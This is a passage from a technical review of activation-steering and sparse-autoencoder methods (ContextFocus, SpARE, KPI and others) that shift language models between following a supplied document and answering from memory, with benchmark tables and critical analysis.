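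Steering along this direction gave the fine-tuned model a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% when the prompt stated the instruction. The same direction gave 73% in the original chat model, which had never trained on the task and did much worse with the written instruction. In the base model, it gave 0% without examples, but with ten worked examples in the prompt, accuracy was higher than in the fine-tuned model. Minder and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B and found similar directions.

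Steering works best when the model can copy the answer from the document. Models were generally worse at giving the document's answer when they had to derive it. In one test, for example, the document states that 5 = 9 and the question is (5 + 1) / 2, so the model has to calculate the document's answer, which is 5. The researchers also leave open whether the steering direction affects instruction following in general, which is a fair concern because the direction was learned from two opposite instructions.

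### Building the vector from an instruction and a document

ContextFocus needs no fine-tuned model and no optimisation. Anand and colleagues built its steering vector from pairs of prompts, one pair for each of 1,501 items from NQ-Swap. One prompt in each pair contains the question, an altered passage and an instruction to answer from that passage, and the other contains only the question. In one item, the altered passage says that Mirai Nagasu, rather than Rob Reiner, played Mike Stivic in *All in the Family*. The researchers wrote the instruction in 20 ways and picked one at random for each item, so that the vector would not depend on a particular wording.

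To choose the layer, they steered at each one in turn with a multiplier of 2 on 200 held-out NQ-Swap questions and kept the layer with the highest P_s. This was layer 13 in Llama 3.1 8B, layer 11 in Mistral 7B and layer 32 in Llama 3.1 70B, about a third to two fifths of the way through each network. At run time, the method adds the vector at every token the model generates.

The two prompts differ in both the instruction and the document, so either could be responsible for the effect. Anand and colleagues therefore built separate vectors for each. They also tried a multiple-choice version, in which two prompts show the same passage, question and answer options and differ only in the final letter, which selects either the document's answer or the memorised one. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on NQ-Swap, in per cent:

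| Vector | P_s | P_o | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 | 22.8 | 21.7 |
| Document only | 67.0 | 11.4 | 21.6 |
| Instruction only | 64.0 | 18.1 | 17.9 |
| Document and instruction | 75.4 | 8.0 | 16.6 |
| Multiple choice | 69.5 | 12.1 | 18.5 |

The researchers conclude that it is critical to contrast the document and the instruction together. The arithmetic suggests something simpler. The combined vector is exactly the sum of the other two:

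[h(instruction, document, question) − h(document, question)] + [h(document, question) − h(question)] = h(instruction, document, question) − h(question)

The gains in P_s are also nearly additive. The document vector adds 11.5 points and the instruction vector adds 8.5, while the combined vector adds 19.9, so each part seems to contribute separately. The combined vector is also probably longer than either part, and a larger multiplier on one part alone might close some of the gap with the combined vector.

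When the researchers built vectors from ConFiQA's training questions instead, the one from 1,500 examples pointed in almost the same direction as the one from 13,500, with a cosine similarity of 0.9999 (1 means the same direction). Building a vector from 1,500 examples took about 13 minutes on an A100 processor. The choice of data may matter more than the amount, since the ConFiQA vectors raised P_s on ConFiQA's own single-fact questions only to about 55%, while the NQ-Swap vector raised it to 71%. The researchers do not comment on this gap, and the two experiments may have used different settings.

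### How hard to push

Too much steering damages the text. Anand and colleagues varied the steering vector's multiplier and measured how often the model got stuck repeating itself on 1,000 single-fact questions from ConFiQA. The last column below gives the share of outputs that immediately repeated a sequence of one to three tokens often enough to exceed a fixed threshold.

| Multiplier | P_s | P_o | Neither | M_R | Looping outputs |
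|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.1 | 30.4 | 33.5 | 45.7 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 60.3 | 17.7 | 22.0 | 22.7 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 70.8 | 7.5 | 21.7 | 9.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 57.3 | 5.9 | 36.8 | 9.3 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 24.3 | 5.0 | 70.7 | 17.1 | 52.9 |

P_s peaks at a multiplier of 2 and drops by 13.5 points at 3. Only 4.2% of outputs loop at 3, so repetition explains just part of the drop. Some answers also stop too soon. For example, when asked for the head of Starbucks with a multiplier of 3, the model output "Brian Nic". M_R is slightly better at 3 than at 2, so tuning the strength on that ratio alone would have led to the worse setting.

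Steering can also stop the model from answering from memory when the document lacks the answer. In one example, the passage describes the first *Harry Potter* book and the question is about a prophecy in the fifth. The unsteered model answered at length from memory. With a multiplier of 1, it said the passage does not mention the prophecy. A publisher might want this behaviour, but a reader who just wanted to know about the prophecy would be worse off. With a multiplier of 3, the answer degenerated into repetitions of "mother's".

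### A direction that works both ways

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, tested whether one direction could push a model toward either source. They compared a question on its own with the same question after a false passage, and kept only the items on which the passage had changed the model's answer. The model also had to answer four paraphrases of the question correctly without the passage, to show that it really knew the fact. Their vector is

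v = average activation for the question alone − average activation for the passage and question

A positive multiplier therefore favours memory and a negative one favours the document, which reverses the ContextFocus convention. Apart from the sign and the selection of items, this vector is the same as the document-only vector from the ablation above.

Lou and colleagues chose the layer where the two average activations had the lowest cosine similarity, without measuring any answers. They excluded the final layer if its separation reflected an answer the model had already reached. This rule selected layer 10 in Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 in both Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, and layer 21 in Qwen3 8B. As a check, they steered at every layer and found that layers with a larger separation generally gave more control. They added the vector only once, at the last token of the prompt.

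On NQ-Swap, steering Llama 3.1 8B toward memory raised the share of memorised answers from 33.7% to 56.8%. Steering it toward the document raised the share of document answers from 49.4% to 55.5%. Vectors made from random splits of the data had almost no effect. Even with the most contextual evidence for the false answer that the researchers tried, steering toward memory raised the share of memorised answers from 17.1% to 47.9%.

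At intermediate strengths, the answer often combines the passage's claim with the model's memory. Given a passage that credits Cliff Williams with founding the Ming dynasty, Gemma first answered "Cliff Williams", then "Cliff Williams (Zhu Yuanzhang)" and finally "Zhu Yuanzhang" as the steering toward memory got stronger. Steering failed to change some answers. When a passage placed the George V Coast in Africa, the model answered "Africa" at every strength tried, although its memorized answer was "Antarctica".

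The effect of steering can depend heavily on where in a layer the vector is added. Lou and colleagues normally add it at the end of the layer, which raised Gemma's share of memorised answers from 32.8% without steering to 80.9%. Adding it between the attention and feed-forward parts raised the share to only 33.8%. In Mistral, however, this midway position worked better for steering toward the document, at 71.1% compared with 60.2% at the end of the layer.

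### Does the direction represent a choice of source?

Lou and colleagues argue that their direction reflects competition between the document and the model's memory, not just a general sensitivity to context. To test this, they built two more vectors in the same way, one from documents that agree with the model's memory and one from irrelevant documents. Neither kind creates the conflict that the original vector is supposed to capture. Among the tests below, ParaConflict contains the one-sentence and full-paragraph falsehoods from Li and colleagues' experiments, and CounterFact contains single facts with one element altered. The figures are the percentage of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that come from the source steering favours.

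| Test | Steered toward | Unsteered | Conflicting documents | Agreeing documents | Irrelevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | Memory | 15.9 | 86.5 | 72.6 | 74.0 |
| MacNoise | Memory | 46.2 | 73.5 | 67.1 | 62.1 |
| Memo Trap | Memory | 67.1 | 84.1 | 71.7 | 75.3 |
| CounterFact | Memory | 36.0 | 54.4 | 46.1 | 49.1 |
| ParaConflict | Document | 81.7 | 96.5 | 84.4 | 83.2 |
| MacNoise | Document | 27.4 | 44.5 | 31.2 | 34.0 |
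| Memo Trap | Document | 29.7 | 57.0 | 49.9 | 47.5 |
| CounterFact | Document | 60.8 | 64.1 | 57.6 | 55.1 |

The vector from conflicting documents works best in every row, which supports the claim that it contains more than the fact that a document is present. But that fact may account for most of its effect toward memory. On ParaConflict, the vector from irrelevant documents gained 58 points, compared with 71 for the vector from conflicting documents. On the other three tests, its gain was between about half and 70% as large. Subtracting the signal that a document is present probably makes the model behave more as if it had seen only the question, and so answer from memory.

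The evidence for a specific direction is stronger when steering toward the document. In that setting, the control vectors had little effect on ParaConflict, produced less than half of the gain on MacNoise and lowered the score on CounterFact. Memo Trap, whose prompts contain an instruction instead of a document, is the exception. However, the three vectors are very similar, with cosine similarities of 0.87 to 0.90. A direct contrast between conflicting and agreeing documents would cancel most of what the vectors share and test the claim more strictly.

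Steering also reduces accuracy on questions without a conflicting document. The unsteered model answered all of these questions correctly. Steering toward the document lowered accuracy to between 85.5% and 91.7%, depending on the test, and steering toward memory lowered it to between 80.8% and 98.0%. It is odd that steering toward memory damages answers from memory. One explanation is that the activations already lie at the memory end of the direction when there is no document, and the added vector moves them past it.

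A larger doubt is that steering can reduce the number of valid outputs. In a check of different strengths on MacNoise, the share of memorised answers rose from 46.7% without steering to 72.4% at the selected strength, but the number of valid outputs fell from 1,047 to 749. If the reported rates are shares of valid outputs, as seems likely, the number of memorised answers rose only from about 489 to 542 on MacNoise and fell from about 780 to 753 on CounterFact. Counting every lost output as a failure would eliminate the improvement in four of the eight combinations of test and direction. The large gain toward memory on ParaConflict would remain, since almost no outputs were lost there.

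### Retrieved pages, long conversations and rules

A vector would be much more useful if an operator could build it once and use it for many tasks. Lou and colleagues applied the vector from NQ-Swap to other tests of factual conflict without rebuilding it. How well it transferred varied by test and model. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering toward memory raised the share of memorised answers on ParaConflict from 15.8% to 83.9%, but on CounterFact only from 35.7% to 38.9%. In Gemma, the same procedure raised the CounterFact share from 48.0% to 76.8%.

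They then applied it to seven benchmarks of three other kinds. RGB and CRAG test retrieval. LoCoMo, LoCoMo-Plus and LongMemEval contain questions about facts from earlier in long conversations. IFEval and FollowBench test whether a response follows rules about its form and content. The table gives scores before and after steering. Higher scores mean better use of the material in the prompt.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
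|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | 62.0 → 82.0 | 72.0 → 79.0 | 71.0 → 88.0 | 81.0 → 86.0 |
| CRAG | 23.7 → 25.8 | 27.5 → 30.0 | 26.6 → 27.7 | 27.3 → 28.5 |
| LoCoMo | 8.5 → 13.2 | 9.8 → 13.1 | 8.8 → 10.5 | 9.4 → 10.7 |
| LoCoMo-Plus | 32.7 → 36.7 | 28.2 → 45.4 | 9.2 → 17.2 | 32.7 → 35.9 |
| LongMemEval | 43.2 → 45.4 | 42.8 → 43.8 | 42.0 → 44.2 | 40.2 → 41.6 |
| IFEval | 33.6 → 35.0 | 34.9 → 36.2 | 29.2 → 30.5 | 25.1 → 29.4 |
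| FollowBench | 14.5 → 14.9 | 15.7 → 18.3 | 16.1 → 17.0 | 14.9 → 15.9 |

Every score rises, but the most consistent large gains are on RGB, which closely resembles the conflicts used to build the vector. Its 100 items contain deliberately false passages, and the model earns points by repeating them. In one case, steering changed the model's answer for the winner of the 2018 World Cup final from France to Germany. CRAG, whose web snippets may be old or irrelevant, is closer to ordinary retrieval, and its gains are 1.1 to 2.5 points. Many of the other gains are not much larger than the reported uncertainty of about one point.

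The paper's worked examples for these tasks list positive multipliers for answers that moved from memory to the document, including the World Cup answer, but by the paper's definition a positive multiplier should move answers from the document to memory. The appendix may just use the reverse sign, but it would be safer to check the vector's direction on a few examples before reusing it.

These results seem to conflict with the poor reuse across tasks that Shih and colleagues found, where a direction learned from colours barely worked for materials. The difference is partly due to the tests. Shih's swaps used only values that occur in normal runs, while ordinary steering can push activations much further and so may get results from a direction that fits the new task only loosely. Both of Shih's prompts also contained a claim, so the effect of a claim simply being present cancelled out. That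 effect remains in the vector from Lou and colleagues, and it may be the part that transfers between tasks. Shih and colleagues caution that tasks could share a nonlinear representation even if their linear directions differ.

### Code, stored notes and competing documents

Outside question answering, there is less evidence, and it is less favourable. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) studied conflicts in Python programming. They had Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters solve a problem. A second prompt then stated that a function used in the solution had been removed from the language, or replaced by an identical function with a new name. The models mostly kept using the old function.

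To build the vector, Bae and colleagues subtracted the average activation on ordinary prompts from the average on conflicting ones. They kept only the part of this difference that lay along the weights of a probe trained to predict which source the model would use. They measured success on the prompts where the unsteered model had not followed the desired source. On the HumanEvalPlus programming problems, steering the 8B model toward memory worked in 26.1% of these cases, and steering it toward the prompt worked in 10.5%. On the MBPPPlus problems, the figures were 20.0% and 5.7%. The figures for steering toward memory are uncertain because the models already followed memory on most prompts, and the reported averages imply that only about 20 cases remained for each figure.

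A vector built from questions about capitals and Olympic winners succeeded in 12.6% of cases on code in the 8B model, about as often as the vectors built from code. In the smaller models it succeeded in less than 3% of cases. All of these rates are low, perhaps partly because the difference between conflicting and ordinary prompts reflects the presence of a conflict but not necessarily which side should win. The scoring is also generous in that it counts any program that omits the removed function as following the notice of removal, even if the program doesn't work.

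Assistants that keep notes on past conversations show an even clearer failure. Software such as mem0 has a language model extract facts from a conversation, store them and put the relevant ones into later prompts. Developers call this agent memory, but this report treats the notes as contextual knowledge. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built one direction in Qwen3 8B from prompts with and without such notes, and a second from prompts that gave the same facts as a plain block of context. Adding either direction acted on a group of features near layer 34 of 36.

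The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74 but different effects. Adding the first to prompts with notes moved the margin between the two competing answers by 2.30. Adding it to plain-context prompts, which presented the same facts differently, moved the margin by 1.02 in the opposite direction. The second direction moved the margin by only 0.32 on the plain-context prompts it was derived from, and had almost no effect on prompts with notes.

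Mao and colleagues also found that the effect of steering depended on model size. In the 14B model, positive and negative pushes along the notes direction had opposite effects, as expected. In the 4B model, strong pushes either way made the notes' answer less likely. Lou and colleagues report gains on long conversations, so a vector built from documents can sometimes help with this kind of material, at least at an earlier layer. But an operator cannot infer from a high cosine similarity that a vector will help, and has to test it on prompts in the system's format.

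Steering a model toward its context also doesn't determine which document it should follow when the retrieved documents disagree. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, found that models give too much weight to whichever document comes first. To correct this, they run the model on each document separately, average the activations, and subtract the activation produced by a prompt containing all the documents. Adding the resulting vector moves the model's activations toward what they would be if it gave every document equal weight.

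On questions where the documents describe different times, the balancing vector raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 19.5% to 38.7%. When Yang and colleagues instead steered the model toward the context in general, accuracy reached 34.7%. The balancing vector gave higher accuracy in five of the six comparisons across two models and three kinds of question. The exception was OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on the questions about time, where general steering toward the context reached 65.5% and the balancing vector reached 64.1%.

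## Editing sparse-autoencoder features

Most of the steering vectors above are differences between average activations on two sets of prompts, so they include differences that don't affect which source the model follows. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. This allows a more selective edit, because an operator can strengthen or weaken only the features linked to the choice between document and memory.

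### From an activation to a list of features

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation h and computes a list z, with one number for each feature in the dictionary:

z = σ(W h + b₁)

Training sets the weights W and b₁, and the function σ turns negative or weak values into zeros. The decoder uses the list to rebuild an approximation of the original activation:

g(z) = z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + zₙfₙ + b₂

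Each f is a fixed direction in activation space, and zᵢ measures how strongly feature i is present. Training brings g(z) as close as possible to h while keeping almost all of z at zero. For Llama 3 8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, Zhao and colleagues used SAEs with 131,072 features. The SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), a public collection for Qwen models, keep only the 50 or 100 largest values at each token.

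Some features represent something recognisable, such as a language or a writing style. In one example from *Qwen-Scope*, a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, and one of the most active features represented Chinese text. Suppressing that feature kept the reply in English. In another example, activating a feature for classical Chinese changed the style of a story but not its direction.

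Zhao and colleagues argue that editing features should disturb a model less than editing activations directly, because a single number in an activation can take part in many unrelated features, and changing it may affect all of them. However, the edit that reaches the model is still an ordinary vector, and a sum of even two feature directions usually changes all 4,096 numbers. Any advantage over a plain steering vector must therefore come from a better choice of direction or from adjusting the edit to each prompt.

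Evidence on SAE steering from tasks other than knowledge conflicts is mixed. In the benchmark AxBench, GPT-4o rates how well a steered model follows an instruction while working in a given concept, such as baseball. Simple baselines outperformed SAEs in the original tests. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, repeated the test with features matched to the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. SAE steering then came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model, but prompting still did better. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and expect it to be less useful in production than in research.

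### How SpARE builds and applies its edit

Zhao and colleagues named their method SpARE. It needs a few hundred example prompts at most, and its performance levelled off at about 128. The preparation has four steps:

1. Run the model on questions with altered passages, and sort the prompts by whether the model gave the document's answer or the memorised one. Record the activation at the last token of each prompt.
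2. Encode these activations with the SAE for that layer, and average each feature's value separately over the two groups.
3. Calculate the mutual information between each feature and the answer given, which measures how much the feature's value reveals about the model's choice. Keep the highest-ranked features, up to a fixed share of the layer's total mutual information. The share was 7% for Llama 3 8B and 1% for Gemma 2 9B.
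4. Build two target lists. In z_C, each kept feature that was more active when the model followed the document gets its average value from that group, and every other entry is zero. In z_M, the features that were more active when the model used its memory get their averages in the same way.

The mutual information for feature i is

I(Zᵢ; Y) = Σ P(z, y) log [P(z, y) / (P(z) P(y))]

where the sum runs over the feature's values z and the two possible answers y. It is zero when the feature and the answer are unrelated. The method never requires anyone to know what a feature means. In Gemma, it selected about 400 of the roughly 786,000 features in six layers, with about 240 linked to the document and 160 to memory.

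At run time, SpARE edits only the activation at the last token of the prompt. To steer the model toward memory, it computes how much of each document feature to remove and how much of each memory feature to add:

z⁻ = min(z, z_C)

z⁺ = max(z_M − z, 0)

h′ = h + α(−g(z⁻) + g(z⁺))

The multiplier α sets the strength. To steer toward the document, one swaps z_C and z_M.

Suppose that there are only two selected features. Feature A is linked to the document and averages 4 when the model follows it, while feature B is linked to memory and averages 3 when the model relies on that. The targets are then z_C = (4, 0) and z_M = (0, 3). If the current prompt gives z = (5, 1), then

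z⁻ = (min(5, 4), min(1, 0)) = (4, 0)

z⁺ = (max(0 − 5, 0), max(3 − 1, 0)) = (0, 2)

With α = 1, the edit subtracts 4 units of direction A and adds 2 units of direction B. If A had been at 1 instead of 5, SpARE would have subtracted only 1 unit, and if B had already been above 3, SpARE would not have added any of it. Steering the same prompt toward the document would remove 1 unit of B and leave A alone, since A is already above its target. A plain steering vector would apply a change of the same size to every prompt.

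These limits hold exactly only when α is 1, but the experiments used values from 1.8 to 3. At α = 2, SpARE would subtract 8 units of A from an activation that contains 5, which is more than the feature could fall on its own. The minimum and maximum then set the proportions of the edit but no longer keep it within the normal range.

It might seem simpler to edit z and give the decoder's output to the model in place of h. Zhao and colleagues tried this, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. The decoder only approximates the activation, and the part it misses, h − g(z), evidently contains information that the model needs. Jørgensen and Hansen keep that part by adding it back after the edit. If z′ = z − z⁻ + z⁺ is the edited list, this gives

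g(z′) + [h − g(z)] = h − g(z⁻) + g(z⁺)

The right-hand side is SpARE's formula with α = 1. Adding the edit to h therefore has the same effect as editing the features and adding back the SAE's reconstruction error, and it also allows α to be larger than 1.

### Results in both directions

In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a passage reports that Geoffrey Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, and the question asks for a notable award. Llama 2 7B answered with the Nobel Prize when steered toward the document and the Turing Award when steered toward memory. A second passage credits Hinton with writing the song "Shake It Off", and the model answered Hinton when steered toward the document and Taylor Swift when steered toward memory.

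The full evaluation compared SpARE with several methods that intervene while the model runs:

- TaskVec replaces the activation at one layer with the average from prompts that show the desired behaviour.
- ActAdd adds that average and subtracts the opposite one, much like the steering vectors described earlier.
- SEA computes an edit from positive, negative and neutral examples, in a linear and a nonlinear version.
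- DoLa compares the predictions of later and earlier layers.
- Context-aware decoding (CAD) compares predictions with and without the document.

Another baseline prompts the model with three worked examples of following or ignoring altered passages. For each method, the first table gives EM_C, the percentage of responses that exactly match the document's answer when the method steers toward the document.

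| Method | NQ-Swap, Llama 3 8B | NQ-Swap, Llama 2 7B | NQ-Swap, Gemma 2 9B | MacNoise, Llama 3 8B | MacNoise, Llama 2 7B | MacNoise, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 42.7 | 41.7 | 46.0 | 69.4 | 62.4 | 59.3 |
| TaskVec | 41.9 | 38.3 | 45.5 | 88.5 | 86.9 | 59.3 |
| ActAdd | 51.9 | 47.5 | 46.9 | 73.0 | 69.6 | 59.7 |
| SEA, linear | 43.6 | 47.7 | 53.0 | 69.8 | 67.3 | 60.3 |
| SEA, nonlinear | 57.1 | 48.0 | 61.5 | 72.0 | 68.2 | 61.5 |
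| DoLa | 44.3 | 33.5 | 15.9 | 68.5 | 51.0 | 23.3 |
| CAD | 65.7 | 54.7 | 63.1 | 78.7 | 70.1 | 64.1 |
| Worked examples | 73.4 | 63.3 | 70.2 | 51.8 | 47.5 | 47.2 |
| SpARE | 77.7 | 69.3 | 73.8 | 92.2 | 87.3 | 88.0 |

The second gives EM_M, the percentage that exactly match the memorised answer, when each method steers toward memory.

| Method | NQ-Swap, Llama 3 8B | NQ-Swap, Llama 2 7B | NQ-Swap, Gemma 2 9B | MacNoise, Llama 3 8B | MacNoise, Llama 2 7B | MacNoise, Gemma 2 9B |
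|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.6 | 22.2 | 26.3 | 19.0 | 22.4 | 17.1 |
| TaskVec | 24.2 | 24.9 | 29.9 | 21.2 | 22.9 | 28.9 |
| ActAdd | 37.9 | 31.4 | 27.7 | 26.2 | 27.5 | 29.8 |
| SEA, linear | 21.0 | 23.7 | 24.4 | 12.8 | 15.6 | 28.1 |
| SEA, nonlinear | 13.6 | 16.7 | 23.8 | 14.2 | 16.2 | 28.1 |
| DoLa | 25.5 | 16.5 | 20.6 | 16.5 | 15.7 | 19.8 |
| CAD | 33.7 | 31.2 | 41.2 | 28.6 | 30.8 | 33.2 |
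| Worked examples | 43.7 | 31.7 | 43.1 | 29.5 | 31.2 | 21.9 |
| SpARE | 47.5 | 43.8 | 44.1 | 30.7 | 35.4 | 35.5 |

SpARE has the highest score in every column, though some of its leads are within the reported variation. On NQ-Swap with Gemma, for instance, it beat worked examples by only one point when steering toward memory. TaskVec, which uses no SAE, came within half a point of SpARE on MacNoise with Llama 2 7B when steering toward the document.

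The worked examples performed inconsistently as a baseline. On NQ-Swap they came second in both directions for all three models, but on MacNoise the examples meant to encourage use of the document lowered EM_C by 12 to 18 points. Zhao and colleagues do not explain this. They also did not test a written instruction to rely on the passage, which takes almost no effort and is the first thing most operators would try. Lou and colleagues later re-tested SpARE alongside other methods.

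Some of the gain probably has little to do with choosing a source. Without steering, Llama 3 8B gave the document's answer on 42.7% of NQ-Swap questions and the memorised answer on 26.6%, or 69.3% in total. SpARE reached 77.7%, so at least 8 points of its gain came from responses that originally matched neither answer. Steering may have only shortened some of those responses enough for them to count as exact matches.

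Steering toward memory was less successful than steering toward the context. Even with SpARE, Llama 3 8B gave the memorised answer less than half the time on NQ-Swap and less than a third of the time on MacNoise. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to models' general preference for the context. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026), which also steers with vectors, found that copying is easier to induce than recall. This may be because the document's answer is already in the prompt, whereas the model has to retrieve the memorised answer from its weights and give it in nearly the expected wording.

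When SpARE steered Llama 3 8B toward the document at layer 15, the residual stream became more skewed from about layer 19 on. The same change occurs in unedited runs when the model follows the document, so the edit seems to reproduce at least one aspect of the model's normal behaviour. Steering toward memory made the stream less skewed.

### Does the edit need both removal and addition?

Zhao and colleagues tested three reduced versions of SpARE on NQ-Swap. The first kept the two targets but did not adjust the edit to the current activation, and it did about as well as no steering. The second only removed the unwanted features and scored zero in both directions, meaning the model gave neither the document's answer nor the memorised one. The third only added the desired features and did worse than no steering.

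They conclude that removal erases the original behaviour but that the model must also be steered toward the new one. That is reasonable, but the zero may also reflect damage. With α at 2 or more, the edit can subtract over twice as much of a feature as the activation contains, which may leave an activation that later layers cannot use. Testing removal with α = 1 would help separate the two explanations.

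Whether adding features alone fails also depends on which features are used. Later work got better results than SpARE by only adding features, using a much smaller set at high strength.

### Finding the features that matter

SpARE selects features by correlation, so its list can include features that accompany the model's choice without causing it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* by steering one feature at a time on 200 development questions. In layers 30 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, most features had little effect, but a few individually corrected more answers than SpARE did by editing its whole set. Mutual information was a poor predictor of which features would work best, since the most useful one in layer 30 ranked below several weak ones.

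They suggest that a feature can correlate with following the document because a stronger feature activates it. Steering the weaker feature then adds noise. Their method, Key Path Identification (KPI), looks for features that many others activate:

1. In each of a range of layers, take the ten features with the highest mutual information among those that are more active when the model follows the document.
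2. Steer each of these candidates alone on ten questions. In its own layer and every later one, find the five features whose activations rise most.
3. Draw an arrow from the steered feature to each of those five that is also a candidate. The result is the interaction graph.
4. Rank the candidates by the number of arrows pointing to them.
5. Steer the top-ranked features one at a time on 200 questions. The layer containing the most effective one becomes the key layer.
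6. Keep the top-ranked features in the key layer and earlier layers, and add all of them at the last token of the prompt.

For step 2, the effect of steering feature u on feature v is

Δ(u → v) = average of (activation of v with u steered − activation of v unsteered)

Features in later layers tend to have more incoming arrows simply because more candidates come before them. Step 5 counters this by testing how the features affect answers. Building the graph for Gemma took 3.9 hours on one A100 processor.

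KPI kept between 8 and 15 features, depending on the model and test. Gemma needed 8 on MacNoise and 11 on NQ-Swap, and six features appear in both sets. At run time, each selected feature adds its decoder direction, scaled to about its largest recorded activation:

h′ = h + c aᵢ fᵢ

Here aᵢ is that largest activation and c is a coefficient between 0.9 and 1.5. This is the steering formula from the previous section, with a direction chosen from the SAE's dictionary.

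The strongest feature in Gemma is in layer 28. Steering it made most attention heads in the next important layer attend more to the document's answer. Steering a strong feature in layer 24 lowered attention to the answer in many heads of the layer immediately after, but raised it in later layers, apparently by activating other useful features first. Adding the layer 28 feature's direction in earlier layers worked about as well as adding it in layer 28.

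### Answers corrected and answers broken

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on questions that the model had first answered from memory despite an altered passage. They separately tested it on ordinary passages that the model had already handled correctly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after steering. In the first two columns of figures, the correct answer is the one in the document.

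| Test and model | First wrong: SpARE | First wrong: KPI | First right: SpARE | First right: KPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap, Llama 3 8B | 68.8 | 72.8 | 88.2 | 95.0 |
| NQ-Swap, Llama 3.1 8B | 48.8 | 50.7 | 84.5 | 98.0 |
| NQ-Swap, Gemma 2 9B | 69.5 | 79.3 | 76.8 | 99.2 |
| MacNoise, Llama 3 8B | 55.7 | 63.8 | 82.8 | 95.2 |
| MacNoise, Llama 3.1 8B | 54.3 | 58.5 | 82.0 | 96.7 |
| MacNoise, Gemma 2 9B | 43.0 | 75.8 | 95.3 | 95.5 |

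The other methods corrected fewer answers. Worked examples fixed 7.5% to 22.8% of the failures, and context-aware decoding fixed 8.2% to 17.0%. STA, another method that steers many SAE features at once, fixed 14.8% to 61.2%.

KPI's advantage over SpARE in correcting answers is uneven. Zhang and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18%, from 56.7% to 66.8%, or about 10 points. More than half of this gain comes from Gemma on MacNoise. Across the other five rows of the results table, the average gain is under 6 points, and in the first two it is within or close to the reported variation.

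The Gemma results also combine two changes. KPI improved on SpARE partly by dropping features and partly by editing layers that SpARE skips. SpARE edits layers 23 to 25 and 29 to 31 of that model, while five of the eight features that KPI selected on MacNoise are in layers 26 to 28. The other three, and the six features that KPI selected in SpARE's layers on NQ-Swap, were already on the list that Zhao and colleagues published. Zhang and colleagues themselves blame SpARE's weak result on MacNoise on its choice of layers. Running SpARE on layers 26 to 28 would show how much dropping features contributes.

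The reduction in damage is more consistent. On ordinary NQ-Swap passages, Gemma's accuracy fell from 100% to 76.8% under SpARE but only to 99.2% under KPI. For a deployed system this difference may matter more than the number of corrections. Suppose that a share f of its questions are conflicts in which the document should win but Gemma answers from memory, and that Gemma answers all the rest correctly. On the NQ-Swap figures, SpARE improves overall accuracy only if

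69.5 f > 23.2 (1 − f)

which requires f to be above about 25%. For KPI the threshold is about 1%. Most RAG systems probably see far fewer than one such conflict in four questions, so an operator who ran SpARE all the time could easily lose accuracy.

The scores on first-wrong cases are not comparable with the whole-dataset scores in the earlier tables, because selecting only failures sets the starting score near zero and leaves out every question on which the model already followed the document. The gap is large even for worked examples, which involve no steering. With Llama 3 8B on NQ-Swap, they score 73.4% in Zhao and colleagues' evaluation and 22.8% in Zhang and colleagues'. The two groups also marked answers differently. Zhao and colleagues used exact match, while Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3 14B as a judge. A whole-dataset score would have to combine the share of failures corrected,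 the share of successes kept, and the results for answers that had matched neither source.

### Effects on other tasks

Zhang and colleagues next reused the features and strengths from NQ-Swap and MacNoise on FaithEval's false science passages. KPI raised accuracy by 6 to 13 points in all six combinations of model and source data. With the settings from NQ-Swap, Llama 3.1 8B went from 48.0% to 60.9%. SpARE's settings did not transfer for the Llama models. They cut Llama 3.1 8B's score to 13.1% and Llama 3 8B's from 51.7% to 22.4%. Gemma was much less affected.

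On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, neither method changed accuracy by as much as one point when it edited only the last prompt token. Arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, which need longer answers, showed more damage:

| Model | No steering | SpARE | KPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 38.2 | 32.0 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9 | 36.7 | 38.8 |
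| Gemma 2 9B | 62.6 | 55.4 | 61.6 |

These percentages use the settings from NQ-Swap. KPI did better than SpARE, but it still lowered Llama 3 8B's score by about 5 points on a task unrelated to documents.

Editing every token is much riskier. When applied this way, SpARE reduced all three models to between 23% and 30% on MMLU, close to random guessing, and their outputs degenerated into fragments of web addresses. KPI kept the two Llama models within about 2 points of their original scores, while Gemma lost between 2 and 9 points, depending on which test had supplied the features. SpARE was designed to act only once, before the first word, but this may give it less control over a long answer. Neither group tested long-form answers to questions with conflicting documents. Zhang and colleagues steered only toward the document, so it is unknown whether a handful of features would also be enough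 to restore memorised answers.

### Choosing the layers

Both methods depend on editing the right layers. SpARE's developers chose layers around the middle of the Llama models, where conflict probes work best. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, proposed an automatic way to choose. For each layer they train a second kind of autoencoder, which compresses an activation into a short sequence of codes from a fixed set. The training also pulls together examples of the same behaviour and separates examples of different ones. Two small sequence models then learn which codes are typical of each behaviour, and the score for an activation is

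r = log P(codes | first behaviour) − log P(codes | second behaviour)

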